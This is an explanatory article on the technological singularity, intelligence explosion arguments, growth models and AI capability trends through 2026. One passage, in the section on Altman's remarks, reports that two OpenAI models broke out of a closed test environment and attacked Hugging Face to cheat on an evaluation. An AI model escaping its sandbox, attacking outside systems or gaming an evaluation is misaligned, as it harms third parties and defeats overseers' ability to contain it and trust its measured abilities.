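# The technological singularity and the picture of many cooperating superintelligent minds

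## What do the singularity and the "hivemind" picture claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast that people can no longer understand the world with their existing models. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote of a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Most people who expect a singularity argue that designing machines is intellectual work, so machines that did intellectual work better than people would also design better machines, which would design better ones again. The statistician I. J. Good named this process the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If it ran fast enough, people could no longer follow the changes it produced.

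In the hivemind picture, the new intelligence would take the form of millions of copies of very capable minds rather than a single great mind. The copies would act almost as one and solve problems that people have not solved, including diseases, poverty and open questions in science. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sums up a version of the idea as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

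The two claims often appear together, but neither depends on the other. A single machine that kept improving itself could bring about a singularity without any copies. A million cooperating copies that never became more capable could still cure many diseases over decades, without the world becoming incomprehensible to people.

### Models, weights and copies

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do. Superintelligence means a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A large, well-organised group of minds might be superintelligent even if none of its members is, just as a company can build airliners though no single engineer there knows how to build one. This is called collective superintelligence. Amodei's geniuses are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which puts them at the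 top of the human range in any one field, or a little above it. Much of what would set them apart from people is their number and speed.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, have the network predict enormous quantities of text, and after each batch adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later they set the network tasks and strengthen whatever led to success, a method called reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. The whole process, called training,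 occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months and produces a file containing the final weights.

Running a model costs far less than training it. A computer loads the finished weights, takes in a question or task, and works out the reply piece by piece without changing the weights. The developer pays for training once, but pays for running the model every time someone uses it. Training a leading model takes so much computing power, commonly called compute, that the same chips can afterwards run a great many instances of it. Amodei puts the number in the millions, with each instance working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except when it has to wait for the physical world or other software.

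Each running instance of a model is a copy with the same weights, though the copies may see different information. One may be reading a patient's scans while another looks for a fault in a payroll program. Making another copy means duplicating a file and finding a computer to load it on, and the new copy has every skill the model learned in training. A surgeon's knowledge, by contrast, is stored in the connections between brain cells. Nobody can read those connections out or write them into another brain, so a hospital that wants ten more surgeons has to wait years while ten more people train.

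In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once a firm has one AI with the skill of its best engineer, it can have a thousand, so its growth would be limited by compute instead of talent. The firm could copy a whole team that had worked well together in the same way. But a copy normally keeps what it learns on the job in its working record, not in the file of weights, so two copies that start the morning identical will know different things by the afternoon unless someone passes the record along.

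An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model proposes an action, such as running a test on a program, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then reads the result and proposes the next step, and this may continue for thousands of rounds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by their "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes the usual version as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A twelve-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has a 50% chance of solving tasks that take people twelve hours, though the agent itself may finish in twenty minutes.

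### Seven propositions

Predictions of a singularity, or of a hivemind that ends disease, combine several claims. *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter from the futurist publisher Transpolitica, includes four in its definition: a radical break in human history, AI more intelligent than humans as the trigger, a short duration, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Together, the singularity and hivemind pictures make seven claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

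1. There is a feedback loop. AI systems would do the research that produces their more capable successors, which is what "recursive self-improvement" means, and each round would make the next more effective. The second half is the harder one to establish. AI could double the pace of research and still set off no explosion, if each further improvement took much more work to find than the last.

2. Many copies can run at once. This is a question of chips, electricity and money, and of how much compute a single copy needs when the model is very capable.

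3. The copies coordinate well. Identical weights would have to bring common aims and easy communication. Dwarkesh expects both, to the point of "approximately no miscommunication", but is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

4. Their combined work is worth far more than one copy's. Good coordination does not settle this. Similar minds tend to make the same mistakes (the term is correlated errors), and a thousandth copy with the same blind spot as the first corrects nothing. Some work also has to happen in sequence, however many workers there are.

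5. The work solves human problems. A cure needs experiments on cells and trials in patients as well as ideas, and good advice on poverty relieves nobody until a government acts on it.

6. The change comes suddenly. Writers mean very different things by this. Vinge thought it might happen "in the blink of an eye", while Transpolitica allows up to about a decade. "Takeoff" is the term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a takeoff can be short or long, smooth or jerky.

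7. People can date the change, or foresee the world after it. It is possible to attempt the one and give up on the other. Vinge named years, expecting to be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and still regarded what would follow as unknowable.

Some of these claims depend on others. In most current versions of the argument, the researchers in the feedback loop are copies, so the strength of the loop depends on how many copies can run and how much they can accomplish together. If a million AI researchers got little more done than ten thousand, the loop would be correspondingly weaker.

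A person can accept many of these claims without accepting the rest, though. Amodei expects millions of copies and a great acceleration of biology, but he doesn't think the copies would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. A person can also expect an intelligence explosion and doubt that it would do people any good. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

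The two claims also conflict, which their supporters do not always notice. If the outcomes of a singularity are practically impossible to foresee, nobody is justified in confidently predicting that the machines will end disease and poverty. In answer to a related worry, Transpolitica argues that people can know a change will be profound without knowing its details, much as they can know that a nuclear bomb on a random trigger will do terrible damage without knowing when it will go off. This seems right, but it supports only the expectation of upheaval and not any of the particular benefits that mostly make up the hivemind picture. To hold both claims, someone has to weaken one of them, most naturally by saying that the world after the change would be hard to foresee in many respects but not in all.

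### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it can complete, at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published a new round of tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by January it was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's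 products, including Anthropic's own AI. AI has also proved famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, and Williams (2026) describes that computer-checked proof, which is 17 million lines long, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Methods for aligning such systems (getting them to pursue what people intend) and for monitoring them remain imperfect.

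Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) noted that the Riemann proof led some people to wonder whether advanced superintelligence had begun. By the definitions above it has not, because they require superiority in nearly every field and mathematics is only one. The models did much worse on the parts of the November tests where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test and weighing an argument are ordinary parts of skilled intellectual work, so on this evidence AI has not quite reached human level either, even though it has done something in mathematics that no person had managed.

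Some evidence already supports the feedback loop. METR spent several months investigating Anthropic from the inside, and its staff found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relays their judgment that automation by AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of pace also falls short of an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising.

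Many forecasts start from time horizons, which also need careful interpretation. Fithian recomputed them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from two to thirty minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, which is a reason to discount the early part of the curve more than the recent part.

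The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious complaint about work outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam objects to extrapolating from benchmarks, and the comparison does not challenge METR's direct measurements of its own tasks. But a feedback loop would have to speed up the work of a laboratory, and the tasks that agents could reliably finish there were still far shorter than the charts would suggest.

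## Where did the idea of a singularity come from, and what are its versions?

Histories of the idea usually begin with John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found computer science and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero.

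Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words. Ulam put no quotation marks around it, though he did around a remark of von Neumann's just before it, and he did not say who had used the word "singularity" or when the conversation took place. The wording is therefore Ulam's, though the thought may well be von Neumann's. The sentence gives only technology in general as the cause and does not mention intelligent machines.

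In 1965, I. J. Good suggested what could cause a singularity. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He thought such a machine would design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations leave out. Good also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not arguing for delay.

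Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was better than any engineer at designing machines could start the loop even if it was poor at writing novels or judging character. Starting the loop doesn't guarantee that it would run away.

Vinge seems to have arrived at the word "singularity" independently. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and wrote about the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to the quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He borrowed the image from physics, comparing a future point in history to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see because no light escapes from within the surrounding boundary, the event horizon. Vinge told the writer Kevin Kelly, whom Elon University quotes, that he chose the name because things are "completely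 unknowable beyond that point". The idea mattered to him as a novelist because it made the distant future hard to write about. He wrote in *Omni* that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Two years later the early AI researcher Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put a feedback loop like Good's into equations. He supposed that engineers would one day build a machine with roughly human ability in mathematics and science. Training the next one would cost little, because the machines could pass the contents of their memories to one another. Within about ten years there might be 10,000 of them, with close to the combined capacity of all the world's computer scientists. The machines would then make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy more machines,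 and according to his equations this growth would reach what he called the "infinity point" about eleven years later.

Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for growth of at least a hundredfold. As an illustration, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. He also expected the machines to predict the results of social action much better than people can, within limits, whereas Vinge expected almost the reverse.

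Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely a much easier route than AI alone, because human beings already embody the solutions to the hardest design problems. He suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

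Vinge also distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of "normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

Speed was part of Vinge's reasoning, though he did not think it was the most important difference. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster still. He called a human-like mind that merely ran fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from human thought in kind, and might include minds that could merge. This strong version makes the future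 opaque. People might guess what a fast human engineer would do next, but they could no more predict a strongly superhuman mind than a dog could predict the engineer.

### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider public and changed its meaning. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he proposed that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces better methods for creating the next. He applied this law to life on Earth as well as to technology. He developed it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045. He kept those dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

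Kurzweil's best evidence concerned computers. He plotted how much calculating speed a thousand dollars bought in 49 machines across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line curved upwards because the time it took for speed at a given price to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. Each type of hardware eventually reached its limits, but another took over, from electromechanical devices and relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil therefore expected computing to keep accelerating after engineers could no longer shrink the transistors on a flat chip.

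Kurzweil also claimed more broadly that technology's overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would bring nearly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, half of it in the final decade. He thought the doubling was itself speeding up, and put the total at about 20,000 years.

The data for this broader claim are much weaker than the computer data, which measure the price of calculation and not progress in general. Technological progress has no agreed unit, so researchers usually list turning points in history and measure the gaps between them. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes how Theodore Modis collected such a list and found that an S-shaped curve fitted it best, with the present about halfway along and a slowdown to follow. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and found acceleration. Sandberg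 points out that recent events are better recorded and look more dramatic to people living now, and that a researcher can easily pick points that fit an expectation.

Kurzweil's singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve. He wrote that there would be no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates would "remain finite". The change would look like a rupture only to people with today's brains, and he expected people to keep up by merging with their machines.

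### Three schools

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several distinct arguments. That year, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

"Accelerating change" is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

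The "event horizon" version of the singularity comes from Vinge. In this version, once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind from the present, with changes that go well beyond new gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person has to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could foresee what superhuman minds will do.

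The "intelligence explosion" school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, centers on Good's loop, in which smarter minds make smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom does in a nuclear chain reaction. The strong version predicts that progress will then run at the speed of transistors instead of brain cells and produce superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

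Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecast of 2099 that extends the historical curve of computer power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress would leave the old curve once faster minds were driving it.

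Vinge and Kurzweil both used trends to predict the singularity, but they disagreed about how much could be said about what follows it. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years because hardware was steadily improving, and he thought the old models would not work afterwards. Kurzweil extended his computing curve past that point, to dates when a thousand dollars, and later one cent, would buy the computing capacity of the whole human race. He admitted that in the 1980s he had found it difficult to look beyond machines smarter than people. After twenty years of thinking about it, he believed that human powers of abstraction were good enough to make "meaningful statements" about life after the singularity.

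That answer may be adequate for general statements, but it doesn't justify the dates. The twentieth-century curve records what human designers achieved with steadily better tools. If machines became the designers, one of the conditions that produced the curve would no longer hold. Growth could then be far faster than the curve, or slower if a new bottleneck appeared, and we can't tell which from the old data. Yudkowsky's criticism seems right on this point.

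Sandberg's survey divides the subject more finely, into nine meanings. He agrees that the main groups are accelerating change, a horizon for prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The others include a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies; a crisis caused by growing complexity; and the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. People who use the word in this last sense expect roughly the opposite of what Kurzweil expects for the years that follow. Yudkowsky rejected that definition because it only names a point on a curve and includes no argument about what would happen there.

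### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Two simple equations show the difference between Kurzweil's kind of growth and growth that reaches infinity. Let x be some quantity, such as computer speed, let x₀ be its value at the start, and let k be a constant. In exponential growth the yearly increase is proportional to x:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt)

The quantity always takes the same time to double, about 0.69/k. It becomes enormous in the end, but it is finite at every date.

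Suppose instead that the increase is proportional to the square of x:

dx/dt = kx²

As a percentage of x, growth now runs at kx a year, so a larger quantity grows faster in percentage terms too. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The bottom of the fraction falls to zero at t = 1/(kx₀), where x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. If kx₀ is 0.05 a year, the quantity starts out growing at 5% a year, just like an exponential with k = 0.05. The first doubling takes 10 years. Growth is then 10% a year, so the next doubling takes 5 years, the one after that 2.5, and so on. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 20, when the formula stops giving a value.

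| Year | Exponential (multiple of start) | Hyperbolic (multiple of start) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first ten years the two columns are fairly close, and an observer with noisy measurements might not be able to tell them apart.

The roboticist Hans Moravec derives the square with a short argument in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumes that each unit of new knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people produce the knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, faster computers find more knowledge per year, and each piece of knowledge multiplies a speed that is already higher. Speed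 therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square, which makes the growth hyperbolic rather than exponential.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any power of x above 1, not only 2, gives an infinity at a finite date. With an exponent of 1.1 and both x and k starting at 1, the infinity comes at t = 10. Sandberg concludes more generally that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

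Solomonoff's infinity point comes from the same mechanism, with money added. He wrote c for the size of the computer-science community, counting people and machines together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Spending at a rate R adds researchers, so dc/dt = Rx. A larger community improves computers faster, so the growth rate of x is Ac, and he set A at 0.1733 to make a community of size 1 double x every four years, the historical pace. Eliminating x gives

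dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² again leads to infinity, for any positive R. If one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), Solomonoff put the infinity 4.62 years away. At a tenth of that spending it was 11.11 years away, and at a hundredth 21.51. In this model, then, a hundred times as much money brings the end less than five times closer.

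Kurzweil's equations do not reach infinity in finite time. In his model, computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending on computers. Spending grows exponentially, regardless of knowledge. The result is "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Sandberg asks why the growth of knowledge should not affect spending. If knowledge made the economy richer, and a richer economy spent more on computers, Kurzweil's equations would reach infinity like the others. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil replied that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify. He also tentatively ruled out faster growth because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

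No physical quantity can follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity. In the example that ends at year 20, the tenth doubling would take about a week, the twentieth ten minutes and the thirtieth about half a second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains the obstacle in terms of "generation time", the time an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. If every generation takes at least a month, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would work, because they add up to two years, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not, because that sum grows without limit. Designing chips and training models will probably always take some time,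 so the paper treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case.

Finite energy and materials also limit growth, and the number of useful facts left to discover may limit it too. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading into space at the speed of light would gain territory only as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. World population roughly followed a hyperbola for a long time but has departed from it since about 1970.

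Quantities that are only ways of measuring something else are an exception. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, but nothing impossible has happened. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

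Some economists rule out explosive equations for the growth of knowledge because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg considers this a mistake, since Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as signs of where a theory stops applying. Solomonoff read his own infinity point the same way. A hyperbolic model should be judged by how well it fits the growth before the infinity. A quantity that rose a thousandfold along such a curve and then levelled off would still have changed the world. Vinge described a different kind of singularity, in which people lose their grasp of events. His essay contains no equations, and this loss could happen under ordinary exponential growth, while people could still follow events through the early part of a hyperbola.

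### A looser word

The heads of AI companies now apply the term to the present. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", though he found the experience so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, whereas Yudkowsky had used it to mean the limit of prediction. A black hole's event horizon fits both readings because it is both a point of no return and a barrier to sight. Altman seems to have meant the point of no return. He expected each new ability to become routine, which fits Kurzweil's smooth curve much better than Vinge's rupture.

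Altman went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk also said on X that the singularity had arrived, in reply to a post that mentioned the break-in. The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, a definition that neither Good nor Vinge used.

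Writing for the University of Sydney, the researchers Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that the word has a precise meaning and that Altman had misused it. On their reading of Vinge, a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and that exceed human intelligence. They argue that today's models do neither. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. Making a smarter model takes a new training run, which people have to start. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

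Riemer and Peter seem right about Altman's claim, though not all of their reasons hold up. Good's loop requires machines that design better machines, and a new training run is one way to build what they design. No machine has to rewrite itself while running. METR's finding that automation is probably the main reason for the lasting faster pace at Anthropic suggests that part of such a loop already exists, even if people still start each round. The argument also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because a machine could surpass people separately in each field. The strongest point against Altman is the unevenness that Riemer and Peter describe. A system that still does badly at ordinary parts of skilled intellectual work lacks the general superiority that Vinge's definition requires. The term "singularity" also has no single precise meaning. Sandberg counted nine, and three of Vinge's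 four routes don't need a self-improving program.

Altman then appeared to move the event back into the future. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Read as dates, his three statements run backwards, placing humanity first past the horizon, then inside the singularity, and then on the eve of it. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) allows a more charitable reading, because it describes a possible "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose exact beginning and end people might dispute. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no observation could show which of the three statements was correct.

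Altman's December remarks come closer to the older meaning. He described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pushed, and said he was not very confident that pushing it would go well for people. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge called the event a singularity because people would lose that ability.

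## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Good set out his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
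4. Once such a machine exists, there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Given Good's definition, the third step is hard to deny. The fourth is a prediction, and it doesn't follow. Each new machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin, and the series might never get far beyond the first. Or a machine might be able to design a successor but never do it.

### Chalmers's version

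In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated the argument so that critics could see which step they had to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI before long.
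2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The premise looks much more plausible now than in 2010, when he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify,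 because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation on its own doesn't either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning, the method behind today's models, probably would qualify.

The third premise has the same gap as Good's fourth step. Chalmers filled it with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, an example Chalmers himself gives, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

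He also showed that the argument can do without a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and some other capacity that people care about and that rises along with it. His summary was "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he listed the ways each part could fail:

- **Self-amplification.** Human intelligence may be close to an upper limit, people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish.
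- **Correlation.** Programming ability might explode without bringing along the ability to solve scientific or social problems.
- **Manifestation.** A disaster or a shortage of resources might stop the process. People, or the machines themselves, might not want to build successors, or someone might actively prevent it.

Only the manifestation failures are defeaters in Chalmers's sense, and he thought a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention the most likely of them. Altman's proposal that governments limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence would be a defeater if governments adopted it. Defeaters do not refute the argument, because its conclusion only covers what happens without them. Diminishing returns, by contrast, would make the third premise false.

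Chalmers had little evidence against diminishing returns. He pointed to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". The philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives two replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and both seem right. The first is that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The second is that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did, so we can learn little about intelligence from the example.

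Chalmers noticed that the argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. An argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples. We have to choose what to measure before we can say whether gains are proportionate.

### The returns parameter

Economists usually measure software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of compute yields. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers of the same quality, efficiency has doubled. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, the total so far, doubles once.

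Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the name "software intelligence explosion" for runaway growth under these conditions. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Two effects then pull against each other:

- For efficiency to double, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
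- Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast.

The first factor divided by the second is 2^(1/r − 1), so each doubling takes that many times as long as the last. The results below assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
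|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling times add up to about 20 months no matter how many doublings there are. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth continues but keeps slowing.

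The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they partly duplicate one another's work, the threshold is still 1, but the doubling times shorten or lengthen more gradually.

### Estimates of r

No one has yet observed AI systems doing all of the research with a fixed stock of chips, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did it. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and the research workforce doubles every nine months, r is 9/6, or 1.5.

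Forethought collected measurements of efficiency from several fields. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running language models of equal performance halved every 3.6 months, though some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a halving time of roughly six months for both training and running language models, and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers.

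Tadepalli (2026) compares this estimate with the other published ones in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They include two from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, and one that Erdil and colleagues based on the history of computer chess. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give their own rough estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year.

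| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, later 2025 paper | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | about 1 | none given |
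| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

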